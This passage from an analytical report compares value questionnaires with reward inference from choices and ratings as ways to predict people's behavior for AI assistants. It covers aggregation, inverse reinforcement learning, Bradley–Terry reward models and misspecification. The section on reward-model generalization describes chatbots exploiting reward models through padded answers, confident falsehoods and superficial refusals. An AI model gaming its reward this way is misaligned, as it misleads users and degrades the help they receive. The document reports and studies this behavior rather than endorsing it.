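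Analyzing only voluntary acts makes sense for studying how people express their values, but predicting behavior also requires predicting acts that aren't voluntary. Participants described 31 percent of the 13,873 acts they reported as imposed by other people or by circumstances.

### Adding up many acts

Values predict a pattern of behavior better than any one act in it. Ana's colleague may be away on Friday, and the next person who needs her help may ask when she is tired, but such accidents tend to cancel out over many occasions, while her concern for others keeps pushing the same way. If a value has the same correlation *r* with each of *n* acts, and the acts have the same variance and correlate with one another at *c*, then:

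correlation with the sum of the acts = *n* × *r* ÷ √(*n* + *n* × (*n* − 1) × *c*)

Suppose the value correlates at .15 with each act and the acts also correlate at .15 with one another. For ten acts, the result is:

10 × .15 ÷ √(10 + 10 × 9 × .15) = 1.5 ÷ 4.85 = .31

The explained variance rises from about 2 percent to nearly 10 percent. The chance that someone above the median on the value is also above the median on the behavior rises from 55 to 60 percent. Each additional act adds less, and with these figures the correlation can never exceed .39.

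The assumption that acts correlate at .15 is reasonable, perhaps slightly low. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, a 2026 paper, cites research in which differences between people accounted for 18 to 33 percent of the moment-to-moment variation in personality, and changes within each person accounted for the rest. The share due to differences between people is also the expected correlation between two random moments in one person's life, so *c* would be between .18 and .33.

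Adding up repeated acts helps much less when they are all of one kind. Ten chicken dinners might correlate at .60 with one another, because whoever eats chicken this week usually eats it next week too. A value that correlates at .15 with one dinner would then correlate at only .19 with the total for all ten. If someone does not connect caring with chickens, that affects every dinner, so it does not average out. This may be why general values predicted behavior so poorly in the Dutch studies, where people reported on weeks or months of behavior but within narrow domains. To benefit much from aggregation, a researcher has to add up different kinds of acts that express the same value.

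Skimina and colleagues came closer to this in another study, in which 703 people in Poland completed the PVQ-RR and reported how often they had done each of 209 activities in the past year. Most correlations between a value and a single activity were weak. The stronger ones were mainly between tradition and religious practices such as praying, and between self-direction in thought and buying and reading books. For each of the nineteen values, the researchers then added up how often people had done the ten activities most closely related to it. These sums correlated with the values at .25 to .45, averaging .32.

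The average is close to the .31 calculated above, but it is inflated because the researchers chose the ten activities with the largest correlations in this sample, and some of those were large by luck. Even if a value had nothing to do with any of the 209 activities, the ten largest correlations among 703 people would average about .09. By the same formula, the sum of those ten activities would correlate with the value at roughly .2 to .3, depending on how closely the activities were related. The results for tradition and self-direction in thought, both .45, are well above that range. The .25 for face (protecting one's public image) falls within it, and only a new sample could show how much of that correlation is real.

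A values profile can be roughly right about a user overall and still often be wrong in a given conversation with an AI assistant. Over hundreds of requests about work, family and money, someone who scores high on security will probably lean toward caution more than most people do. But each piece of advice concerns one decision, and in that decision the user may not prefer the cautious option.

### Situations people have not met before

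The fourth claim behind construct-level targets is that value priorities help predict behavior in new situations. Most requests to an assistant involve situations that are new to the developer but familiar to the user. For example, the developer may have no record of how a user chooses between jobs, but the user has years of experience with work. The evidence on everyday behavior applies to these cases, and it suggests that a value profile only weakly predicts any single choice. Prediction should be harder when the situation is also new to the user, who has no habits to rely on and may not yet have decided which acts serve which values.

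To test this directly, researchers would have to measure people's value priorities before an unfamiliar situation arose, then observe what they did in it. The COVID-19 pandemic created such a situation in early 2020, when few people had ever faced a lockdown. Wolf, Haddock and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of (shared) human values for containing the COVID‐19 pandemic*, expected people who care more about self-transcendence and conservation to follow the new rules more closely.

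Later findings partly support this. Iosifyan, Arina and Nikolaeva (2023), in *Beliefs about COVID-19 as a threat to values*, found that people who valued conservation more reported more precautions, such as handwashing and wearing masks. But seeing the virus as a threat to openness and self-enhancement was also related to taking precautions. So people who value freedom could either resist the rules or follow them in the hope of ending the pandemic sooner.

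The pandemic may also have changed the values meant to predict behavior. Bonetto, Dezecache and colleagues surveyed 1,025 French people during the first lockdown for *Basic human values during the COVID-19 outbreak* (2021). They found that conservation was higher than usual and that openness to change and self-enhancement were lower. The Italian study described earlier found negligible average changes between its two surveys, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if fear of the virus made people both stay at home and rate security higher, values and behavior would correlate in a survey taken that month even if people's earlier values had not predicted their behavior.

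A relationship found at one stage of a crisis may not hold at the next. *Predicting attitudinal and behavioral responses to COVID-19 pandemic using machine learning* used data from 51,404 people in many countries. The most consistent predictor of the precautions people reported was how central being moral was to their self-image. The psychological and demographic measures explained different shares of the variance at different stages of the pandemic and in different cultural regions.

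Francis and McNabb (2022), in *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19*, tested 107 people for another purpose in August 2019, before the pandemic, and surveyed 83 of them again in April 2020. Having pre-pandemic measurements is an advantage, but the earlier test covered moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, rather than value priorities. A sample of 83 is also too small to reliably detect correlations below about .30. They emphasize a result from a much more specific measure taken during the pandemic. People who judged acts such as ignoring social distancing to be morally wrong were more likely to keep following the recommendations.

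That fits the Dutch finding about animals, as does Schuster's (2021) finding in *Following Health Measures in the Pandemic* that people who saw distancing as consistent with their values had stronger intentions to keep a distance. But Schuster's attempt to create this sense of consistency in an experiment failed, which suggests that beliefs about a real, much-discussed act are harder to change than beliefs about an invented one.

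These studies relied on what people said they did or intended to do. None measured people's value priorities before the pandemic and then observed their behavior, so they do not directly test whether a value profile taken today will predict behavior in a situation the person has never faced.

The most relevant evidence comes from the neutral versions in the experiment by Ponizovskiy and colleagues. These versions presented three choices designed to be unfamiliar and left out any information chosen to bear on the value being tested, but people's values predicted their intentions in all three. For example, the more people cared about personal security, the less they wanted to share the ride. Ponizovskiy and colleagues think participants treated each choice as an instance of a kind they already knew, such as trusting a stranger. If so, values help predict what people will do in a new situation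 when they see it as similar to a familiar one. The experiment probably overstates how well values predict behavior in such situations, because the choices were imaginary and participants had described their values only minutes before.

A developer could reasonably use a profile of a user's values to guess which considerations will matter to them in an unfamiliar situation. Predicting the user's likely choice also requires knowing how they see the situation, and asking them is often the simplest way to find out. Whether the user says that sharing a ride seems risky may predict their choice better than their security score does. But value surveys were attractive because developers could measure a person's priorities once and apply them to any topic, and each such question gives up some of that advantage.

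## How reward is inferred from behavior and where the inference fails

The last claim in the case for construct-level targets is that value profiles work better than reward inference from people's choices and ratings. Profiles predict single choices weakly, but developers would still have reason to use them if reward inference were worse. Reward inference starts from behavior, which seems to be an advantage, but it also requires an assumption about how people choose. Many different goals can produce the same behavior, so without such an assumption a developer can't infer anything about what people want from their choices.

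### From choices to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a score that engineers assign to situations and actions. This works well for chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but a score for cleaning a table well is much harder to write down. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward that observed behavior maximizes.

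Suppose a developer wants to learn from a driver's trips what matters to her. A typical method has five steps:

1. Describe every possible route by features such as travel time, tolls and hills.
2. Guess how much each feature matters to her. A route's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.
3. Predict how often someone with that reward would take each route.
4. Compare the predictions with her actual trips. If she used fewer toll roads than predicted, make the weight on tolls more negative.
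5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions match.

Step 3 needs a rule for how rewards lead to choices. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behavior was the best possible, but a real driver does not take the same route every day. Many later methods therefore use a choice rule in which better options are more likely but not certain:

probability of an option ∝ exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and exp(*x*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. The number β describes how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best option. With two options, the rule becomes:

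probability of A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

When a choice has later consequences, the reward in the formula includes the future rewards the person expects, usually discounted for delay.

When people's choices look partly random, economists usually assume that they have good reasons the observer cannot see, while machine learning researchers often treat the variation as noise or error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that both explanations lead to the same formula under common assumptions. If a driver takes a slow route one day in four, the formula fits equally well whether she was visiting a friend or missed her turn. An assistant should treat these cases differently, respecting her reasons and helping her avoid her mistakes.

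The method can work well in narrow domains. In an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, it correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes held back for testing. Google Maps later inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

### From ratings to a reward model

Chatbot developers use the same choice rule to fit reward models to annotators' comparisons of answers. The rule, usually with β fixed at 1, turns the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted probability that an annotator will prefer one to the other. Researchers call this the Bradley–Terry model.

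If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, for example, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69 percent. If the annotator does prefer it, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the annotator picks the other answer, training narrows the gap, and the adjustment is more than twice as strong because the predicted probability of that choice was lower. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

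The Bradley–Terry model assumes that annotators' inconsistencies follow one particular pattern. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) questions whether this pattern fits when a language model does the rating instead of a person, and also tests a method that assumes no noise.

Most reward models pool the judgments of many people. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators always prefer short answers and 27 always prefer long ones. The reward model learns that short answers are moderately better, just as it would if every annotator chose short answers 73% of the time. A chatbot trained on that score would give everyone short answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the learned reward depends on how developers combine judgments and should not be mistaken for a measure of people's welfare.

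### What choices leave open

Even for one person with unlimited data, choices do not determine the reward. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73 percent of the time. Several combinations of β and reward fit this exactly:

| β | Reward of tea minus reward of coffee | Description of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prefers tea but chooses somewhat inconsistently |
| 2 | 0.5 | Prefers tea half as strongly but chooses more consistently |
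| −1 | −1 | Prefers coffee but tends to pick the drink they like less |

In each row, β times the difference in reward is 1, so every row gives the same choice probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. Watching the person order another thousand drinks would make the 73 percent estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between the rows. Adding the same amount to both rewards would also leave the probability unchanged.

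The rows with β = 1 and β = 2 both imply that the person likes tea better, which is enough to decide what to serve them. The difference between the rows matters when an AI system has to compare people. If Ana picks tea 73 percent of the time, Ben picks coffee 73 percent of the time and there is only one pot, the system cannot tell from their choices who would be more disappointed. Similarly, centered value scores do not show how strong people's convictions are.

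The standard models assume that β is positive, meaning that people are more likely to choose the options they prefer. This rules out a β of −1, which seems absurd for a choice of drinks. But people with an addiction may repeatedly choose what they would rather not have, so the assumption can fail for some of the choices where it matters most.

Some reward models estimate both the average reward of an answer and how much that reward varies, to reflect disagreement among annotators. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons between answers alone cannot determine both. Developers can determine them by also collecting judgments of single answers, if those judgments show how likely each answer is to clear two different thresholds, such as being acceptable and being excellent.

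Choices with later consequences are also ambiguous because the reward may come from the choice itself or from what follows. Suppose the accountant takes an evening course that always leads to a promotion. She may enjoy the course (+2) and not care about the promotion (0), or she may find the course a chore (−1) and want the promotion (+3). If she does not discount the future, the total is 2 either way, so she would take the course equally often. But if her employer stopped promoting people who took the course, she would keep taking it in the first case and stop in the second.

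*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains the general result that behavior in one environment determines the reward except for an amount attached to each situation. An observer can move this amount between what people get now and what they expect later without changing the predicted behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that under the standard choice models this ambiguity is harmless as long as developers use the reward in the environment where they learned it, but that it can make the reward fail in a new environment.

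Researchers can narrow down which rewards might explain a person's behavior by watching that person in two environments where acts have sufficiently different consequences, such as before and after the employer changes its policy. They can also fix the reward of one option in advance. For example, a study of readers of serialized fiction, described by Rawat and Rust, assumed that quitting a story was worth exactly zero. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the equivalent result for ratings, where the best-fitting reward is unique once developers know the reward of a reference answer. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed reward is wrong, the model can fit past choices perfectly and still mispredict what people do when conditions change.

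The inferred reward also depends on what developers assume about raters. When people compare short clips of behavior, they may judge how much reward each clip contains or how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the reward is easier to identify if raters judge the shortfall. Like much recent work, the paper describes all the rewards that fit the comparisons instead of trying to remove all ambiguity, and then examines what developers can still guarantee.

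### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (everything that turns wants into acts, including biases and mistakes). An observer sees only the acts. Any reward could produce those acts if combined with the right planner, so the acts alone can't rule out any reward.

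Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. Suppose Ana joins a gym every January and stops going in March. These explanations all fit:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be fit | She plans sensibly but overestimates her future willpower |
| To pay for a gym and not go | She always does what she wants most at that moment |
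| Nothing | She would act the same way whatever she wanted |
| To be unfit | She always does what would make sense for someone with the opposite goal |

Most people would choose the explanation in which Ana wants to be fit, but that explanation has to specify how much she overestimates her willpower and in which situations. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanations in which she wants nothing, or wants whatever she does, need little more than a record of what she did, so a preference for simplicity favors them. The explanation in which she wants to be unfit is about as complex as the one in which she wants to be fit, because it only reverses the goal and the planning.

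Observing Ana in more situations would help show whether she enjoys a course or wants the promotion, but the same four kinds of explanation would still fit whatever she did next. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them.

The proof that any reward can fit any behavior takes one line and shows only that inferring reward requires some assumption, which developers already make when they adopt a choice rule. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that sensible explanations are more complex than empty ones is stronger, but they present it as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. They are fairly hopeful about the practical problem. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions,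 and a few of these might be enough for an AI system to infer the rest from data. For example, assuming that people usually pick the drink they like better rules out a β of −1.

Researchers can also study situations where they already know the goal. Professional tennis players want to win the game, so a study that Rawat and Rust cite could use the direction of their serves to infer how they believed each serve affected their chances of winning. It found that the players' mistakes came from distorted beliefs. Such findings could help researchers interpret choices where the goal is unknown, provided people make similar mistakes in both kinds of situation.

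We could also ask Ana why she joined the gym. Her reply is also behavior, so it is informative only if she usually knows what she wants and tries to say it. Value surveys rest on the same assumption, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too. They are still useful as a second source of evidence because their errors have partly different causes. Self-flattery distorts survey answers, while haste, habit and lack of money distort choices. If Ana says she cares about her health and also takes the stairs when nobody is watching, we can reasonably be more confident that she does care about it.

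### When the model of human choice is wrong

Inferred goals can be wrong when the assumed choice rule is only roughly true. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and tried to recover their goals. One simulated person looks only a few steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward without considering a larger one farther away. An algorithm that uses the standard choice rule infers that the nearby reward is almost as large. Across the simulations, applying the standard rule to biased people harmed the inference much more than the biases themselves did. When the algorithm used the correct model of a person's bias, the bias sometimes made their goals easier to infer.

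A small error in the assumed discount rate can greatly distort the values inferred from behavior. Suppose Ana discounts the future by 5 percent a year, and a pension that starts in 20 years will be worth 100 to her when it arrives. Today she treats it as worth 100 × 0.95²⁰, or about 36, and will give up other things worth up to that amount to get it. An algorithm that assumes she discounts by only 1 percent a year will infer from her choices that the pension will be worth 36 ÷ 0.99²⁰, or about 44, when it arrives. It will therefore underestimate by more than half how much she cares about a secure old age.

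Skalse and Abate studied such errors mathematically in several papers. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they counted an inferred reward as correct if it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward. Some errors are harmless by this standard, such as using a β of 2 for someone whose β is 1, which halves all the inferred differences in reward but doesn't change the ranking.

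In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that very mild errors in the assumed model of how people choose can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their longer 2024 paper identifies wrong assumptions about the discount rate and the consequences of each act as two important sources of error. Small deviations in the observed behavior can also have large effects on the inferred reward.

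People act on what they believe will happen, so their mistaken beliefs about consequences are likely to be a common source of error in reward inference. If an algorithm assumes that people's beliefs are accurate, it will infer that someone who refuses a vaccine because they think it is dangerous cares little about their health. Reward inference therefore needs information about people's beliefs, which value surveys leave out.

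Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do confirm that the inferred reward can be badly wrong when people's behavior departs only slightly from the assumed model, if it departs at exactly the acts the algorithm happens to observe. But they consider this coincidence unlikely, and they prove that under certain conditions the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behavior. The main condition is roughly that once raising a reward has made an act less attractive, raising it further never makes that act more attractive again.

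Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Many players failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed skilled play would infer the wrong destination. As the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behavior into the assumed model, the inferred position improved steadily, and they found no sign that a small error in the model led to a disastrous result.

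This result is encouraging, but the algorithm had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved the model using the same behavior it was supposed to describe. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice, and that Hong and colleagues' measure of error can be small even when two rewards favor opposite behavior. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their main condition fails in some simple problems.

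The two groups' results are compatible, because an error can be proportional to its cause and still be large. For discount rates, the limit that Hong and colleagues derive on the error in the model of behavior is:

2 × number of options × largest reward × difference in discount factors ÷ ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

In the pension example, the factors are 0.99 and 0.95. With two options and a largest reward of 1, the limit is 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.04 ÷ (0.01 × 0.05), or 320, which is far too high to be useful. With factors of 0.5 and 0.46, which suit a person who hardly looks ahead, the limit is about 0.6. The guarantee is much stronger for quick choices, such as which answer to read, than for careers and pensions, where people's values probably matter more.

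### Learning people's biases

Some researchers build specific findings from psychology into their models of how people choose, for instance that people are especially impatient about the near future or dislike risk. This works only for biases that someone has already described. Developers could instead try to learn how people choose, rather than assume it.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried a more general approach. They trained a model to reproduce how a person turns goals into actions, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. The problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe still forced them to make assumptions, so they either gave the model some tasks with known goals or started it from nearly rational behavior and let it adapt. They concluded that learning biases is difficult without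 prior knowledge and faces serious practical obstacles.

For a chatbot, the approach would require knowing what users really wanted in at least some conversations. Developers could ask them follow-up questions, for example whether they still think the advice was good after a month. But those answers would again be self-reports.

### Situations outside the training data

A reward inferred from behavior is most reliable in situations like those it came from. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward from city traffic. If the learning method confuses what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city but fail on country roads. In a simulation they also describe, researchers disabled two legs of a four-legged robot. A method that mainly copied earlier behavior then failed completely, but one that had separated the reward from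 the robot's way of moving allowed it to learn to crawl.

Reward models for chatbots face an additional difficulty, because training the chatbot changes the answers that the reward model scores. Suppose annotators compared answers of 100 to 300 words and tended to prefer the longer ones because they were more thorough. The reward model might learn to add 0.5 points for every 100 words. During training, the chatbot could then learn to pad its answers to 1,500 words, which would get 7.5 points for length, compared with 1.5 for a good answer of 300 words. By the choice rule, the reward model would assign a 99.8 percent probability to people preferring the padded answer, although the annotators never compared answers of that length.

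*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the trained chatbot's answers. A chatbot that learns to exploit this gap can produce overlong answers, confident falsehoods and superficial refusals.

Recent tests suggest that the problem persists and that larger models alone do not solve it. In *RM-Distiller* (2026), a standard Bradley–Terry reward model did very badly on a benchmark designed to expose biases because it relied on superficial patterns. A reward model trained on a large language model's more detailed judgments was much more robust. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that larger models perform about as well as smaller ones from the same series. Models that evaluate robots from video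 detect a dropped object far more often than one placed in the wrong spot. The paper attributes such gaps partly to training data that consist mostly of successful attempts and artificial failures.

Learned rewards sometimes work in new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments in which models fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would change its behavior. They also cite a self-driving system whose inferred reward guided it well in situations outside its training data. In these cases the researchers studied a narrow set of choices and could make well-founded assumptions about them. A general-purpose assistant gets questions about almost everything, so it is much harder to know which assumptions hold.

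Unlike a value profile, which gives little guidance on particular options, a reward model gives every option a precise score, even options for which it has no relevant evidence. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the chatbot close to its original behavior and by collecting new ratings of its current answers, but they then need more ratings from people whenever its behavior changes.

### Ratings as a way of asking people

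The ratings used to infer reward resemble survey answers, even though they are classed as behavior. An annotator who picks the better of two answers is reporting a judgment, usually about someone else's question and with nothing personal at stake. Ratings can therefore be distorted in some of the same ways as questionnaire answers, for example by the annotator's wish to appear responsible. An annotator might approve of an answer that recommends exercise but not follow that advice themselves.

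Survey research also resembles reward inference. Researchers could apply the choice rule behind reward models to the choices among values that Lake and colleagues collected. Survey researchers rely on a model of how people respond, and if that model assumes equal intercepts across countries when they actually differ, it is wrong in the same way that a model of human choice can be wrong in reward inference.

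Values questionnaires, ratings and observed choices differ mainly in how specific they are and how much depends on them. A questionnaire is the most general, ratings concern particular texts, and a driver's choice of route or an employee's resignation has consequences for the person who makes it. Specific judgments contain more detail about the case at hand but are harder to apply to other cases.

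Developers can also combine survey scores with observed behavior. They cannot tell from the accountant's choices alone whether she takes the evening course because she enjoys studying or because she wants the promotion. A high score on achievement and a low one on self-direction in thought would make the promotion somewhat more likely to be the reason. Since values predict single choices only weakly, the scores would be grounds for favoring that explanation only until someone asks her or her circumstances change.

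## Surveys and observed behavior compared as predictors

The fifth claim behind construct-level targets depends on whether value surveys or reward inference better predicts what the same people do later, since both can fail. Suppose a company wants to forecast whether Ana, the respondent from earlier examples, will choose the cautious option when she asks its assistant about her pension. The company has her answers to the 57-item PVQ-RR and a log of 2,000 choices she made while planning trips.

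To compare the two sources fairly, the company would use each to predict the same pension choice for the same users. The choice should come after both measurements, because someone who has just picked a cautious pension may describe herself as cautious. The company should not fit either method to pension choices, and it should use similar amounts of data or report how the result changes as the log grows from 57 choices to 2,000. If Ana reports her choice on another questionnaire, the survey has an advantage because her answering habits affect both, and recording the choice as another click gives the log a similar advantage through her clicking habits.

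None of the studies below meets all of these conditions, and the condition a study misses often favors the side that won.

### Questionnaires and behavioral tasks

Psychologists use both questionnaires and behavioral tasks to measure self-control and willingness to take risks. The tasks record what people do in an artificial situation. In one, people pump up a simulated balloon that earns more money with each pump but may burst. Results from such tasks resemble the data used for reward inference because they record choices, often with money at stake.

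For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin a day of tests that produced 39 scores for risk taking. Of these, 22 came from questionnaires, nine from tasks and eight from reports of actual risky activities, such as smoking, drug use and gambling. Six months later, 109 of the participants retook the tests. The table shows average correlations.

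| | With questionnaires | With tasks | With reported activities | With the same measure six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | .20 | .06 | .13 | .68 |
| Tasks | .06 | .08 | .03 | .46 |
| Reported activities | .13 | .03 | .18 | .65 |

Results from the tasks hardly correlated even with one another, so someone who kept pumping the balloon was barely more likely than others to pick a risky lottery. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference from the questionnaires and reported activities. Scores on this factor correlated at .85 over six months, but they explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks. Correcting for noise raised the correlations, but the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, also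 found behavioral measures considerably less stable than self-reports.

These results show which measures are consistent, but they are weaker evidence about prediction, because people reported their activities in the same session as the other measures. Mata, Frey and colleagues noted in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2018 that the field lacked studies of the short- and long-term outcomes of risk preference.

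A study of self-control comes closer to testing prediction. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) had 522 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk complete 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks, and report on their drinking, smoking, drug use, weight, mental health and finances. They condensed the questionnaires into 12 scores and the tasks into five, then predicted these outcomes for people whose data they had not used to fit the model.

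The questionnaires explained 10 percent of the variance in these outcomes on average, ranging from 3 to 29 percent, while the tasks explained 1 percent on average and never more than 6. This gives roughly a 60 percent chance of placing someone on the correct side of the median with questionnaires and 53 percent with tasks. Adding the tasks to the questionnaires clearly improved the prediction of only one outcome, which combined income and life milestones.

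The same team had 150 of the participants repeat all the questionnaires and tasks after an average of 115 days (Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2017, *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*). The average retest reliability was .80 for questionnaires and .45 for tasks. Noise explains at most part of the tasks' failure, because the five condensed task scores were much more reliable than the individual tasks and still predicted almost nothing. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that the tasks measure abilities that matter little for these outcomes, or that laboratory tasks are too contrived to reflect everyday behavior.

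The questionnaires had an advantage because the outcomes were also self-reports from the same people. Some of their questions were also close to the outcome itself. For example, a score for control over eating predicted obesity. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may infer their traits from their behavior, such as concluding that they are impulsive because they drink heavily. A questionnaire would then be an indirect record of past behavior.

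Shared self-flattery doesn't seem to explain everything, though. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which self-reported impulsivity correlated at about .5 with other people's reports, while behavioral tasks correlated with those reports at only about .1. They suggest that people answer questions about risk by recalling typical episodes from their lives. If so, the comparison was partly between a summary of years of real behavior and a few minutes of artificial behavior, and the summary did better. This supports asking people about themselves, but it is hardly evidence against learning from a long record of what they do. Neither study measured Schwartz's values.

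### Why a robust effect can rank people poorly

The tasks are weak predictors partly because researchers designed them to demonstrate average effects in groups. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a printed word, and they are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink than when the word "blue" does. As *Reliability and statistical power* explains, researchers can demonstrate this effect even in small samples, yet a person's score often changes considerably from one session to the next. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, retested people on seven classic tasks of this kind and found reliabilities from 0 to .82.

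Reliability depends on how much people truly differ compared with how noisy their scores are:

reliability = variance of true differences ÷ (variance of true differences + variance of noise)

Suppose mismatched words slow people down by 60 milliseconds on average. People's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The reliability is 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or .20. But with 50 participants, the average effect is about 19 standard errors above zero, so an experimenter would almost never miss it. If the true scores correlated at .40 with some perfectly measured outcome, the observed correlation would be only .40 × √.20, or .18.

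When people differ little on an experimental task, the average effect is easier to detect, and tasks with this property have become popular. A questionnaire meant to tell people apart needs large differences between them, because small differences make its scores less reliable. Comparing groups instead of individuals does not avoid this problem. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows that low reliability also makes differences between groups look smaller.

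An AI system that learns from behavior can measure it more reliably than a psychologist can in one laboratory session. If a single measurement has a reliability of .45, the average of ten has a reliability of about .89, and an assistant may see hundreds of a user's choices. The more serious problem for reward inference is that the condensed task scores were reliable and still failed to predict life outcomes. A system can therefore measure precisely how someone behaves in one setting and learn little about what that person does elsewhere.

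### Past behavior as a predictor

Outside the laboratory, people's past behavior can predict their future behavior well if their circumstances stay the same. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood distinguished two ways that past behavior predicts future behavior. When people often do something in a constant setting, it becomes a habit, and how often they did it before predicts how often they will do it again. When they do something rarely, or the setting is unstable, they have to decide each time, and their intentions are the better predictor.

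Intentions are self-reports, but each concerns a particular act, so this finding does not favor general value surveys. Asking Ana whether she plans to cycle to work next month is much more specific than asking how important nature is to her.

The study by Frey and colleagues allows a rough comparison for a stable setting. Reports of risky activities correlated at .65 with the same reports six months later, while questionnaires about risk correlated with such activities at only .13. A well-chosen questionnaire could do better than .13, because that figure averages over unrelated pairs, such as attitudes to investment and heavy drinking. The .65 correlation is helped by asking people the same questions twice. Even so, asking whether a person smokes now is a better way to predict whether they will be smoking in six months than asking about their attitudes to risk.

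Past acts can lose their advantage over surveys when the setting changes. In an earlier example, a value correlated at .15 with each of a person's acts, and the acts correlated at .15 with one another. One past act therefore predicted the next as well as the value score did, and several past acts predicted it better. Now suppose the next act takes place in a setting that shares only the relevant value with the old one. If the questionnaire measures that value without error, an old act correlates with the new one at only .15 × .15, or about .02, while the value score still correlates with it at .15.

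| Predictor | Correlation with an act in the old setting | Correlation with an act in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Value score | .15 | .15 |
| One past act | .15 | .02 |
| Ten past acts | .31 | .05 |
| A hundred past acts | .38 | .06 |

Collecting more behavior from the old setting barely improves predictions in the new one. If the value score is noisy, the value links behavior in the two settings more strongly than the observed .15 suggests. With a reliability of .57, the average for the PVQ-21, the last three figures rise to about .04, .08 and .10, still below the survey's figure.

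The example assumes that the value score predicts the new act as well as it predicts the old ones, which is doubtful because people disagree about which acts serve a value. Values are also not the only influence that real settings share, since a person's income, family and temperament affect choices about both travel and pensions. Ten past acts would predict the new act as well as the survey does if each correlated with it at about .07. The advocates' claim about new situations therefore depends on how strongly people's choices in one area correlate with their choices in another, which researchers could measure.

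An assistant has no record of a new user's behavior, but it could give them a ten-minute survey on the first day. Based on the table, the survey would predict their behavior about as well as observing one relevant choice.

### Simulations of individuals

Researchers now give language models information about a person and ask the models to answer as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults to simulate in this way. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and a personality questionnaire. They then played five economic games for real money, in which they could share, trust or cooperate. Two weeks later they repeated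 the survey, questionnaire and games.

In the 2026 revision, the model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers gave it different kinds of information about each person, and it predicted answers they had withheld. For the games, the table shows the average distance between predicted and actual choices on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower numbers mean more accurate predictions.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games |
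|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, or the average choice | 59.3% | .28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | .27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | .28 |
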